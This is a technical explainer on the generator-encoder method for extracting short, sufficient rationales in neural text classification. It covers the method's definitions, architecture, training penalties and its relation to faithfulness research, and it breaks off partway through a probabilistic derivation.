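# The generator-encoder framework for extracting rationales in text classification

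## What counts as a rationale

In the generator-encoder framework for text classification, a rationale is the few words of the input that the model selects to justify each prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the framework in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016). Their model has two neural networks, which are trained together. The generator selects the rationale from the text, and the encoder predicts the label from those words alone.

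A text classifier assigns a label or score to a piece of writing, such as a star rating to a product review. A neural text classifier turns each word into a list of numbers and passes these lists through layers of arithmetic with many adjustable coefficients (about 323,000 in the encoder that Lei and colleagues chose). Training adjusts the coefficients until the outputs match the known labels. This produces a working function from texts to labels but no record of which words mattered for which label, and reading the coefficients does not reveal it.

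Accuracy is no help here, since it only counts how often the predicted label is right. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, give a good illustration. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, using a well-known collection of newsgroup posts, and it labelled 94% of the held-out messages correctly. Then they looked at which words had pushed an individual prediction one way or the other, and found "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The word "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The held-out messages came from the same collection, so the accident of formatting raised the test score too. (This classifier was a support vector machine, an older kind of model than a neural network, but nothing in the argument depends on that.)

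### Short, coherent and sufficient

Lei and colleagues define a rationale as a subset of the input words that forms short, coherent pieces of text, such as phrases, and is sufficient for the prediction in place of the whole text. They had fields like medicine in mind, where a doctor may need to check the basis of a prediction before choosing a treatment.

Let x be the text, gen(x) the words selected from it, and enc the function from words to a prediction. Sufficiency means that enc(gen(x)) is nearly equal to enc(x), even though gen(x) contains only a few words. Sufficiency and shortness are each trivial to achieve alone, because the full text is always sufficient and an empty selection is as short as possible.

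The paper's opening example is a beer review that gives separate star ratings to aspects of the beer, such as its look and smell. The reviewer gave five stars for look and four for smell. The reviewer first expresses some doubt about whether the beer is true to its style, then describes its colour, finish and carbonation, and ends with its caramel aroma. The rationale for the look rating is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Someone who read only those words would guess a high rating for look but would have no evidence about the smell. So a rationale is always specific to a particular prediction, and the same review needs a different one for each aspect.

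Under this definition, a rationale can leave out relevant words. The same sentence of the review also mentions a "relatively brilliant finish" and limited carbonation, which plainly concern the beer's look, but the rationale omits them. Sufficiency puts no condition on the unselected words. Later papers use the term "comprehensiveness" for the stricter requirement that those words carry little information about the label.

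The definition is also slightly ambiguous about what the words must suffice for. Lei and colleagues (2016) describe words that lead to the same prediction as the full text. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), who adopt the 2016 setting in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, describe words that lead to a correct prediction. The two readings conflict when the full-text model is wrong, because words that reproduce its mistake are sufficient only under the 2016 wording. That wording seems more useful for finding out why a model went wrong.

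### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers judge explanations of a model's predictions by their faithfulness and their plausibility, which are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the prediction. Plausibility is how well it agrees with what people consider the relevant evidence, and so how convincing they find it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that authors often don't say which they are measuring.

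An explanation can be useful and fairly plausible without being faithful. Suppose a hypothetical system highlights words in a text to show which ones counted for the classifier's output. When the output is correct, it highlights random content words, and when the output is wrong, it highlights random punctuation marks. People who use the system do better at their own task because correct answers come with sensible-looking explanations, which helps them judge when to trust the classifier. Yet the explanations are completely unfaithful, because the highlights have no connection with how the classifier arrived at its output.

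The newsgroup classifier shows the reverse. "Posting" is absurd as evidence of atheism, but highlighting it exposed the classifier's fault. Highlighting "God" and "belief" instead would have looked much better and hidden the fault. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the practical danger with a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In that setting, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

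They therefore argue that human approval cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation matched it would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation is completely faithful, since it simplifies the process it describes, and they prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which tasks and on which inputs.

### Attention, LIME and explanations in new words

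Several other techniques produce something that looks like a rationale. The closest is attention, a component of many neural text models. Whereas a rationale either includes or excludes each word, attention gives every word a weight, makes the weights sum to one, and uses them to average the network's internal states. Readers can view the weights as a heat map over the text, but even words with small weights can still influence the prediction. In a recurrent network, which processes a text word by word, the state at one word also contains information from its neighbours.

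Lei and colleagues describe their method as a type of stochastic attention, with selection in a separate module so that a designer can directly control what kinds are acceptable. Attention once had a reputation for being inherently interpretable, but Jacovi and Goldberg cite three papers from 2019 that cast doubt on its faithfulness. They advise treating "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs checking, and this applies to Lei and colleagues' 2016 design as much as to attention.

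A method can also explain a classifier that has already been trained. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro and colleagues used to examine their newsgroup classifier, treats the trained model as a black box. To explain the label of one text, LIME makes many copies of the text with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each copy. It then fits a linear model, a weighted sum over the presence or absence of words, to the classifier's outputs by minimizing the sum of π(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² over all copies. Here f is the classifier, g is the linear model, z is a copy, z′ is its list of present and absent words, and π(z) is a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original. LIME caps how many words may have a non-zero coefficient, and the words that do are the explanation.

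The linear model is a stand-in for the classifier, and a stand-in can be a poor fit. Ribeiro and colleagues say as much: where the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text in question, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. They consider the method fairly robust to noise from the random deletions, while *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the procedure has sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. What LIME offers in return is generality, since it works on any classifier. The 2016 design requires training a new one, in which the selection of words is a step on the way to the prediction. (Whether that step makes the rationale faithful is a further question.)

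A model can also explain its prediction in newly written sentences. Lei and colleagues exclude these abstractive rationales and consider only extractive ones, which contain only words from the input. The terminology can be confusing, because *Rationalization* (2017) uses its title word for natural-language explanations generated by a translation network. Written explanations can be richer than an extracted phrase, but they have no built-in connection to the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that training a separate text-generating component on explanations written by people favours plausibility and does not guarantee faithfulness.

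Plausibility and faithfulness may still go together in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation on two datasets between plausibility scores given by the language model GPT-4o and the paper's own measure of faithfulness. The sample was small, as the paper cautions, and a correlation across models would not show that any single plausible explanation is faithful.

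### Why learn from labels alone

In earlier work, a "rationale" was something people supplied. For *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) had an annotator highlight phrases in 1,800 film reviews that gave reasons to see the film or avoid it. They then made copies of each review with a highlighted phrase deleted, and trained the classifier to be less sure of its label on the copy than on the original. With 1,600 training reviews, this raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. The highlights served as extra training data, and the finished classifier still produced only a label. The model of Lei and colleagues trains without any highlights and produces them with every prediction.

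In one of the 2007 experiments, a classifier trained only on the highlighted phrases did worse than one trained on the reviews with those phrases removed. This does not necessarily show that the phrases are insufficient, because nobody had highlighted the test reviews, so the classifier trained on phrases had to classify whole reviews. An encoder that receives only selected words, both during and after training, does not face that mismatch. The result does suggest that the phrases people highlight leave out much that a classifier can learn from.

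One argument for using labels alone is that marking rationales takes time. Three of the four annotators whom Zaidan and colleagues timed took roughly twice as long when they marked phrases along with the label, and the fourth took more than four times as long. McAuley, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2012), in *Learning Attitudes and Attributes from Multi-Aspect Reviews*, collected about 1.59 million beer reviews from the website BeerAdvocate and wanted people to mark which aspect each sentence discussed in 1,000 of them. Crowd workers agreed with McAuley's own labels in only about 30% of cases, little better than chance. Two annotators who knew about beer agreed with each other, but the job took about 40 hours. At that pace, annotating the whole collection would take more than 60,000 hours, even though sentence labels are coarser than word labels. The star ratings need no extra annotation because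 they come with the reviews.

Lei and colleagues assume that a model with rationales must train on the same data as a model without them, which they say is the only option in most practical applications. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) describes collecting rationales from annotators at scale as expensive, and instead generates them from labelled texts with Lei and colleagues' 2016 design.

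Human annotators also disagree about which phrases to mark. A second student marked at least part of 69.6% of the phrases that one paid student highlighted for Zaidan and colleagues, while the first student marked only 42.3% of the second's. In four cases, one annotator highlighted a phrase as grounds for a positive verdict and another highlighted part of it as grounds for a negative one. Even if annotators agreed perfectly, a model would learn from their marks only what people find relevant. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot provide supervision for faithfulness, for the same reason that they cannot judge it.

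### Earlier models that picked out evidence

Models could learn to find evidence from ratings alone before 2016. Titov and McDonald (2008), in *A Joint Model of Text and Aspect Ratings for Sentiment Summarization*, wanted to summarize opinions by showing each aspect's rating alongside the review fragments that support it. Their model assigns each word to a topic, ties certain topics to rated aspects, and learns these assignments together with classifiers that predict the ratings. Bastings and colleagues, including Titov, later described this as jointly training a classifier and a stochastic mask, where a mask is a sequence of zeros and ones marking which words to keep. The model draws its assignments by Gibbs sampling, which redraws one word's assignment at a time while holding the others fixed.

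In the simplest version of the model, only the words in an aspect's topic could help predict that aspect's rating, which comes close to the sufficiency condition of 2016. Titov and McDonald rejected this version because a sentence that condemns a product as a whole predicts a low rating for every aspect, so each topic would fill up with general complaints. Their final model instead sums two scores, one from all the words and short word sequences in the review and one from those that belong to the aspect's topic. The extracted words adjust a prediction that also depends on the rest of the text, so they are evidence for the rating but not sufficient for it.

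This worked well for finding relevant text. Titov and McDonald trained the model on 10,000 hotel reviews and tested it on 779 hand-labelled sentences. It reached an average precision (a score that rewards ranking the relevant sentences first) of 75.8% for service and 85.5% for location. Classifiers trained on the sentence labels reached 80.8% and 94.0%. In 2012, McAuley and colleagues also summarized each review by choosing the sentences that best explain its ratings. Both kinds of summary are for readers who want to know about the hotel or the beer, whereas Lei and colleagues wanted to know about the classifier, so they had to keep the unselected words out of its prediction.

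### The assumption about short selections

Lei and colleagues' formal definition requires the selected words to be interpretable. They introduce shortness in the next step, writing, "We will assume that a short selection is interpretable", and from there they limit the number of words and work on sufficiency. Their experiments measure prediction error, overlap with sentences that annotators had marked, and success in finding similar questions. None of the experiments tests how readers interpret a rationale.

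The assumption is harmless for the ruby-red beer, but less so for a selection that consists of "very" and a comma, which is even shorter. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words in an explanation, but they add that what counts as interpretable depends on the audience, and they ran experiments in which non-experts used LIME to pick which of two classifiers would generalize better. Rationales could have been tested in a similar way, though by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument the test would have measured their usefulness but not their faithfulness. Even a perfectly readable rationale covers only part of what a reader might ask, since it shows which words went into the encoder but not how the encoder turned them into five stars.

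## The mask, the generator and the encoder

In a hypothetical example, a model has to predict a beer's smell rating from the five-word review "murky brown but lovely smell". The model first looks up a word vector for each word, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. The generator uses the five vectors to compute a selection probability for each word, say 0.05, 0.04, 0.10, 0.90 and 0.95. One random draw per word then produces a mask such as 0 0 0 1 1, which keeps "lovely smell" and drops the rest. The encoder receives those two words and outputs a number between 0 and 1, say 0.84. Lei and colleagues rescale the ratings from 0–5 stars to that range, so 0.84 stands for 4.2 stars.

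The mask is one sample from the generator, which assigns a probability to every possible mask. Five words allow 2⁵ = 32 masks. Here the mask 0 0 0 1 1 has probability 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.70. The mask that keeps only "smell" has about 0.08, as does the one that keeps "but lovely smell", and the other 29 share the remaining 0.14. Lei (2017) illustrates the generator this way in his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, showing several copies of one review with different words highlighted and a probability beside each copy. The real reviews average about 145 words, which allows more than 10⁴³ masks, so the generator needs a compact rule for assigning the probabilities.

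### Two ways to select words

Whether "lovely" matters for the smell rating depends on what it describes, so the generator needs context from both sides of a word. It runs two recurrent networks over the whole review, one from left to right and one from right to left. Each has a state, a list of 200 numbers that changes with every word. Write uₜ for the left-to-right state at word t and vₜ for the right-to-left state. The probability of selecting word t is then

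p(zₜ = 1 | x) = σ(w · [uₜ; vₜ] + b)

where x is the text, zₜ is the mask's entry for word t, [uₜ; vₜ] is the two states joined into one list, w and b are learned coefficients, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At "lovely", the state vₜ already contains information about "smell". A generator trained on smell ratings can therefore give the word a high probability here and a low one in "lovely colour".

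In the simpler version of the generator, the probability of a whole mask is the product of the probabilities for its entries:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) · p(z₂ | x) · … · p(zₙ | x)

Lei and colleagues call this independent selection. Given the text, the draws are independent, so selecting "lovely" makes selecting "smell" neither more nor less likely. The name is a little misleading, though, since each word's probability of selection depends on the whole text.

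The recurrent generator drops that restriction. It has a further state sₜ, which carries information about the choices made so far:

p(zₜ = 1 | x, z₁, …, zₜ₋₁) = σ(w · [uₜ; vₜ; sₜ₋₁] + b)

sₜ = f([uₜ; vₜ; zₜ], sₜ₋₁)

Here f is another recurrent network. The generator draws z₁, updates s, draws z₂ using the updated s, and so on to the end of the review. The probability of the mask is again a product, but each factor now depends on the earlier draws. In principle, this form could represent any distribution over masks, because the chain rule of probability allows any joint distribution to be written as such a product. In practice, it is limited by how much information about the earlier draws a small state can hold.

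To see what the dependence adds, suppose the model has to predict the rating for look instead, and that either "murky" or "brown" would be enough. The best short rationale then contains exactly one of them, and either will do. An independent generator that gives each word probability 0.5 selects exactly one of them half the time, both a quarter of the time and neither a quarter of the time. It can guarantee exactly one only by giving one word probability 1 and the other probability 0. A recurrent generator can select "murky" with probability 0.5 and then select "brown" only if it has not selected "murky". Every draw then contains exactly one word, and each word is selected half the time.

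A phrase such as "lovely smell" may be useful only as a whole. A generator that selects each word independently with probability 0.5 will pick just one of the two words half the time. A recurrent generator can avoid this by making the same choice for "smell" as it made for "lovely".

Lei and colleagues' claim that the independent version is "unable to select phrases" seems too strong. In the opening example, an independent generator selected a phrase with probability 0.70 because two neighbouring words both had high probabilities. If the generator gives one mask all the probability, the two versions can select the same words, since both compute their probabilities from the whole text. Independent selection can't express uncertainty between whole phrases, but this matters mainly during training, when the generator has to try out different masks and incurs a penalty for scattered words.

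The same passage of the 2016 paper acknowledges that independent selection is often sufficient, and later implementations vary. *Learning Rationales behind Predictions*, the guide to the 2016 paper's public code, describes a separate implementation of each version. *text_nn*, a reimplementation by another programmer, includes only the independent one. Bastings and colleagues use independent selection for single sentences, but for the beer reviews they add a recurrent network over earlier choices, as in the 2016 design.

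### The encoder

The encoder is also a recurrent network, with its own parameters. It processes the selected words in order, updating a state hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁) at each word, and computes the rating from the final state as σ(W·h + b). If the selected words are "lovely smell", the encoder updates its state twice and then outputs one rating.

The output can also be a list of ratings, one for each aspect. The model still draws a single mask for the review, so the selected words together have to support all the ratings, and the mask doesn't show which word supports which rating. To get a rationale for smell alone, Lei and colleagues train a separate model on smell ratings.

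The encoder doesn't have to be recurrent. Lei and colleagues suggest as alternatives a convolutional network, a boosting classifier (which combines many weak classifiers) or a deep averaging network, which starts by averaging the word vectors and so would discard the order of the selected words. They add that a simpler encoder may work better where rationales follow stereotyped patterns.

### The recurrent convolutional unit

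Lei and colleagues use a recurrent convolutional unit, from Lei's earlier joint work, as the update rule f throughout the model. An ordinary convolution slides a window over the words and computes features from each run of neighbours, for instance every pair. Lei objects in his thesis that "not good", "not so good" and "not nearly as good" express similar sentiments, but the important words are at different distances. His unit therefore also collects features from pairs of words with other words between them, and gives less weight to pairs that are further apart.

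Going through all the pairs one by one would be slow in a long text. The unit instead maintains two running averages, d for single words and c for pairs, and updates both at each word. The update for pairs is

cₜ = λₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + (1 − λₜ) ⊙ (dₜ₋₁ + W xₜ)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and W is a learned matrix. The term dₜ₋₁ + W xₜ pairs the current word with a summary of everything before it. The gate λₜ, which the unit computes from the current word and its own previous state, decides how much of the old average to keep. If λₜ is close to 1, the unit passes over the current word almost entirely. If λₜ is 0 at every word, only directly adjacent pairs remain and the unit reduces to an ordinary convolution. The state hₜ that the unit passes on is the pair average after a bias and a final squashing function.

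The gate is a soft form of selection inside the network. Lei examined it on questions from AskUbuntu, a forum for users of the Ubuntu operating system, using a simplified model with one gate value per word instead of several hundred. That model gave more weight to application names and quoted error messages, which are plausibly the informative parts of a technical question. It performed about 4% worse than the full model, so the full model's gates may behave differently. Gating is awkward for rationales because the encoder also has gates, so it can give little weight to a word that the generator has selected.

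Lei and colleagues chose this unit after comparing it with the long short-term memory (LSTM), a standard recurrent unit. With full reviews as input, their unit had a mean squared error of 0.0087, against 0.0094 for the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues repeated the comparison and got 0.0088 and 0.0089. The advantage in accuracy had almost disappeared, but their version needed only half as many coefficients.

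### How large the networks are

The encoder has two stacked layers of the unit, each with 200 hidden states. The generator has one unit for each direction, also with 200 states. Bastings and colleagues took their settings for the beer reviews from the 2016 paper, and they list 200-dimensional word vectors that stay fixed during training.

These figures nearly determine the number of parameters. A unit with 200 inputs and 200 states has four 200 × 200 matrices and two lists of 200 biases, or 160,400 parameters. Two units have 320,800, close to the 323,000 that Lei and colleagues report for both the independent generator and the encoder. The recurrent generator needs an additional layer for the state s, which brings its total to 358,000. Lei and colleagues give that layer only 30 states to keep the two generators comparable in size.

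Remembering past choices therefore adds about a tenth more coefficients. The encoder and the independent generator together have about 646,000, nearly the same as the LSTM encoder in the 2016 comparison (644,000). So a model that extracts rationales can be about the same size as an ordinary classifier of the time.

### Selecting words before or after the encoder

An attention model can also concentrate its weights on "lovely smell", but it applies them only after a recurrent network has processed the entire review. The model predicts the rating from the weighted average a₁h₁ + … + aₙhₙ, where hₜ is the network's state at word t and aₜ is the weight of that word.

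In the most extreme case, all the weight falls on "smell", and a heat map of the weights would highlight just that word. But the state at "smell" comes after the update for "lovely", so it can differ from the state at the same word in "murky brown but awful smell". The model could therefore predict a high rating for one review and a low rating for the other, even though both heat maps would highlight only "smell".

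If a mask selects only "smell", the encoder receives the same input for both reviews and has to predict the same rating. To separate them, the generator must also select "lovely" and "awful", which puts the deciding words in the rationale where a reader can find them. (Alternatively, it could select different irrelevant words in the two reviews. The generator processes the full text, so its choice can itself carry information about the label.)

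Lei and colleagues built an attention model of this kind as a baseline. To compare it with their own model, they took the words with the largest weights as its rationale. They chose these words after the model had made its prediction from an average over all the states.

Hard selection makes training more difficult because a mask entry can only be 0 or 1. Ordinary gradient training needs small changes in a value to produce small changes in the prediction, as happens when an attention weight moves from 0.30 to 0.31. Lei and colleagues therefore have to estimate the generator's gradient from sampled masks.

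### Skipping words or replacing them with zeros

The model can keep an unselected word out of the encoder by skipping it, so that the encoder goes directly from one selected word to the next. It can also multiply each word vector by its mask entry, which leaves selected vectors unchanged and sets the others to zero. Bastings and colleagues use multiplication, feeding zₜxₜ to the encoder at every position.

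Either way, the encoder gets no information about which words lie behind the gaps, since every skipped word is equally absent and every zeroed word has the same vector. The difference lies in what it can learn about positions. Compare the first review with another one, "lovely head but weak smell", where the head is the foam on the beer:

| Review | Mask | Encoder input with skipping | Encoder input with zeros |
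|---|---|---|---|
| murky brown but lovely smell | 0 0 0 1 1 | lovely smell | 0 0 0 lovely smell |
| lovely head but weak smell | 1 0 0 0 1 | lovely smell | lovely 0 0 0 smell |
| either review | 0 0 0 0 0 | nothing | 0 0 0 0 0 |

With skipping, the encoder receives the same two words in both cases and must give both beers the same smell rating, although the second reviewer called the smell weak. Skipping has joined two distant words into a phrase that the reviewer never wrote. The training penalty on scattered selections discourages such masks but doesn't rule them out. If zero vectors replace the unselected words instead, the gap between the two words remains, and the encoder can treat the two inputs differently. However, it also receives information about position and length that isn't in the selected words. For example, an empty selection still contains one zero vector for each word in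 the review.

How much of this affects the prediction depends on the recurrent unit. The recurrent convolutional unit, for example, keeps a running average of single words. If its gate is fixed at one half, then with skipping, "lovely" has weight 1/4 in that average once the unit has processed "smell". If three zero vectors come between the two words, the weight falls to 1/32, because each zero vector halves the old average and adds nothing. The real gate is learned, so it may stay close to 1 for zero vectors, in which case zeroing behaves almost like skipping.

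Zeros before the first selected word have no such effect on this average, because it is still empty when the encoder processes them. But Bastings and colleagues also run their encoder from right to left, which processes the same zeros last, so they do affect the average in that direction.

A word's position can be informative in beer reviews. One example review in the 2016 paper has the headings "a", "s", "m" and "d", in that order, with the first two standing for appearance and smell. An isolated "nice" near the beginning of such a review probably describes the beer's look. An encoder that receives zeros in place of the unselected words could use this regularity, but a reader who sees only the word "nice" could not. Skipping the unselected words therefore fits the definition of a rationale slightly better, since the selected words are supposed to be sufficient on their own.

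Lei and colleagues write the encoder's output as enc(z, x), a function of the mask and the text, without specifying how the mask acts, so their equations are compatible with both zeroing and skipping. But they describe the generator as a mapping to "shorter sequences of words", which suggests skipping, because zeroing leaves the length unchanged. A program can implement skipping without removing words from the text, by having the encoder process every position and copy its previous state wherever the mask has a 0.

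### Choosing a mask after training

During training, the model samples its masks. If it also sampled them in use, the same review could get different rationales, and possibly different ratings, from one run to the next. In the five-word example, a sampled mask would differ from the most likely one about 30% of the time. Differences are more likely in longer texts. In a 145-word review, about three in four sampled masks would differ from the most likely one, even if the generator assigned 99% probability to the more likely choice for each word.

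Bastings and colleagues avoid this by giving each mask entry its most likely value at test time. A generator that makes plain yes-or-no choices then selects every word whose selection probability exceeds 0.5. If the choices are independent, this also gives the most likely mask overall, because the mask's probability is the product of the probabilities of its entries, and each of those is at its maximum.

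This guarantee fails for a recurrent generator. Suppose it selects "murky" with probability 0.6, and then "brown" with probability 0.55 if it selected "murky" and 0.95 if it didn't. Taking the more likely option for each word in turn selects both words, which has probability 0.33, while selecting only "brown" has probability 0.38. Finding the most probable mask for certain would require searching over combinations, but choosing word by word takes little compute and may be close enough in practice.

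Lei and colleagues do not state whether they sampled masks or took the most likely values when they tested their model. If the generator is nearly certain about every word, the choice would make little difference to averages over many reviews, but it could still change the rationale for an individual review.

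## The training objective and its two penalties

Lei and colleagues train the generator and the encoder to minimize a single cost, which adds two penalties on the mask to the error of the prediction. For a text x with true label y, the cost of a mask z is

cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ · (number of selected words) + λ₂ · (number of switches)

The λ₁ term is the sparsity penalty, which keeps the rationale short. The λ₂ term is the contiguity penalty, which keeps the rationale in phrases by penalizing switches, the places where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. The designer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂ before training. If the encoder predicts several aspects at once, the first term of the objective sums the squared errors over the aspects.

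Take the review "murky brown but lovely smell" again, with the mask 0 0 0 1 1. It selects two words and has one switch, between "but" and "lovely". Suppose the reviewer gave the smell four stars, or 0.8 on the rescaled range, and the encoder predicts 0.84. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, the squared error is 0.0016 and each penalty is 0.0006, so the mask costs 0.0028. (This assumes that the end of the text doesn't count as a switch. The 2016 formula leaves that open, but Bastings and colleagues write the sum over neighbouring pairs inside the text only.)

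### The average over masks

The generator spreads its probability over many masks, so Lei and colleagues minimize the expected cost, summed over all training texts:

minimize Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σ_z p(z | x) · cost(z, x, y)

Training minimizes the expected total loss over the parameters of both networks. In the five-word review, the mask that selects only "smell" has a probability of about 0.08. If the encoder predicts 0.60 from that word alone, the total loss for this mask is 0.0409, nearly all of it squared error. Weighted by its probability, the mask contributes about 0.0032 to the expected total loss, more than the 0.0020 from the mask that selects "lovely smell", which has a probability of 0.70.

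Training can reduce that contribution by shifting the generator's probability from "smell" to "lovely smell" or by changing the encoder's prediction for "smell". Changing the prediction helps little because the new prediction would also apply to beers that smell awful, so selecting "lovely" as well brings the larger gain.

The penalties don't depend on the encoder. They affect the generator only through the masks it produces. Lei and colleagues defend this by arguing that it is easier to assess a finished rationale than to guide how the generator arrives at it.

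For a fixed encoder, the expected cost is a weighted average of the costs of all possible masks, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. The best possible generator would therefore put all its probability on the lowest-cost mask for each text. Training uses sampling to search for that mask, since a long review has far too many masks to try them all.

### The size of the penalties

For the beer models that predict a single aspect, Lei and colleagues chose λ₁ from 0.0002, 0.0003 and 0.0004, and for simplicity set λ₂ = 2λ₁. The whole penalty is then λ₁ times the number of words plus twice the number of switches. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and a 145-word review, it comes to:

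| Selection | Words | Switches | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one inner span of 19 words | 19 | 2 | 0.0069 |
| two inner spans of 10 and 9 words | 19 | 4 | 0.0081 |
| 19 isolated inner words | 19 | 38 | 0.0285 |
| the whole review | 145 | 0 | 0.0435 |

Nineteen words are about 13% of the review, close to the share that the models for appearance select. The full-text encoder's mean squared error was 0.0087, so the penalty for the single span is roughly as large as a typical prediction error, and the penalty for the scattered words is over three times as large. This comparison gives only the order of magnitude, because the full-text encoder and the single-aspect models were trained on different selections of reviews.

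### Leaving out a term

Without the prediction error, the cheapest mask selects nothing, and the label has no influence on the generator.

Bastings and colleagues point out that without the sparsity penalty, nothing prevents the generator from selecting all of the input, which turns the model into a standard text classifier. The contiguity penalty can't stop this, and may even encourage it, because it penalizes switches between selected and unselected words, and only the full and empty masks have no switches.

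Without the contiguity penalty, the 19 isolated words would incur the same total penalty as the 19-word span, 0.0057. The generator could then pick informative adjectives from all over the review and leave out the nouns they describe. A list of adjectives may well be sufficient for the encoder, but it lacks the coherence that the 2016 definition also requires.

Human readers do prefer phrases to scattered words. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) showed annotators rationales from 100 film reviews, including some from a version of the 2016 design rebuilt on BERT, a pretrained language model. For that model's rationales, the annotators rated the readability of contiguous text at an average of 4.17 out of 5 and scattered words at 2.90. But randomly chosen contiguous spans scored 3.80, almost the same as the 3.82 for rationales that people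 had marked. Readability seems to depend mostly on the words being next to each other, and it is a poor measure of whether they are the right words.

Contiguous rationales can also leave out information. On a reading-comprehension dataset, annotators who saw only the rebuilt model's rationales judged 57% of the answers correctly from contiguous text and 66% from scattered words. Jain and colleagues imposed the two formats when they cut each rationale to a fixed length, so this comparison is about contiguous rationales in general and doesn't test the training penalty.

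The contiguity penalty also makes less sense when the selected units are larger than words. A paragraph is already coherent, and the relevant paragraphs need not be adjacent. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021), which selects whole paragraphs from European Court of Human Rights cases, omits the penalty because it didn't help during tuning.

### The price of one more word

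With λ₂ = 2λ₁, the penalty for selecting a word depends on whether its neighbors are selected. Extending a selected span by one word adds λ₁ and no switches. Selecting an isolated inner word adds λ₁ for the word and 2λ₂ for its two switches, or 5λ₁ in total. With λ₁ = 0.0003, these penalties are 0.0003 and 0.0015. Selecting a word that lowers the squared error by 0.001 therefore reduces the total loss only if the word extends a selected span.

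Because the error is squared, the same improvement lowers the loss more when the prediction is further off. Reducing an error from 1 star to 0.9 lowers the loss by 0.0076, which is enough to offset the penalties for selecting five isolated words. Reducing it from 0.2 stars to 0.1 lowers the loss by only 0.0012, which is not enough to offset the penalties for one.

Filling a gap can even reduce the penalty. If two selected phrases have k unselected words between them, selecting those words adds kλ₁ but removes two switches, worth 4λ₁. The penalty therefore changes by (k − 4)λ₁, which is negative for a gap of one, two or three words. In "lovely caramel and also some roasted malt", a generator that selects the first two and the last two words can lower its penalty by 0.0003 if it also selects "and also some". As long as the extra words don't make the prediction worse, selecting them lowers the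 total objective even if they are useless to the encoder. So a word's presence in a rationale is no evidence that the word helped the prediction.

The same arithmetic may explain why the rationale "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" stops before "with a relatively brilliant finish". Extending it through that phrase selects five more words and adds 0.0015 to the penalty, while selecting "brilliant finish" as a separate span adds 0.0018. Leaving the finish out is therefore the right choice if "ruby red-amber color" already gives nearly the right rating.

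### Whose prediction the rationale explains

The 2016 paper defines sufficiency in terms of enc(x), the prediction from the full text. But enc(x) doesn't appear in the cost, whose first term compares the prediction from the rationale with the reviewer's own rating. The paper connects the two with the phrase "In other words", which treats matching the full-text prediction and predicting the rating accurately as the same requirement, although they are different.

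Suppose the reviewer gave four stars (0.8) and an encoder that reads the full text predicts three (0.6). Words that lead to a prediction of 0.6 have a loss of 0.04, while words that lead to 0.8 have a loss of zero. Training therefore favors words that lead to a correct prediction, which is what Bastings and colleagues ask for.

For a given rationale, the squared error is lowest when the encoder outputs the average rating of all the training reviews that produce that rationale. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) derives the corresponding result for classifiers trained with cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the true label. The ideal predictor then outputs the true distribution of labels given the rationale. *Invariant Rationalization* (2020) interprets this kind of training as a search for the part of the input that best predicts the label. It adds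 that several parts of a text can be highly correlated with the label even when only one is a plausible explanation.

None of these descriptions includes a second model, so the rationale can explain only the prediction of the encoder trained with the generator. If a company wants to know why its existing full-text classifier rejected an application, a generator-encoder model trained on the same labels doesn't explain that decision, whereas LIME is at least designed to explain it.

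Comparing the jointly trained encoder's output on the full text with its output on the selection may not make the definition workable. The encoder was trained on short selections, so the outputs might differ only because a full review is unlike its training inputs.

*Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) proves that the mismatch disappears at the optimum, where the predictions from the rationale and from the full input both equal the true distribution of labels given the full text. This requires the rationale to preserve all the information in the text about the label. A sparsity penalty works against this because it makes the model give up a little accuracy whenever including the words needed for it would raise the penalty too much.

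Two models can be similarly accurate and still disagree. A mean squared error of 0.0087 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.47 stars. Two models with that error could make identical predictions, or they could err in opposite directions and differ by about 0.93 stars. Lei and colleagues report that the error from rationales comes close to the full-text error, but not how often the two predictions agree.

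To explain an existing model, a designer could replace y in the objective with that model's output. The loss would then match the 2016 definition, and the generator would be trained to select words that reproduce the model's outputs, including its mistakes. Those words would be enough to reproduce the output, but the existing model may have relied on others.

### The objective as a lower bound

Bastings and colleagues give the objective a probabilistic interpretation. They treat the mask as a latent variable, a quantity that the model assumes but the training data don't contain. The probability of the label is then an average over masks:

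P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The usual way to train such a model is to maximize the logarithm of P(y | x), the log-likelihood. Jensen's inequality says that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

log P(y | x) ≥ Σ_z P(z | x) · log P(y | x, z)

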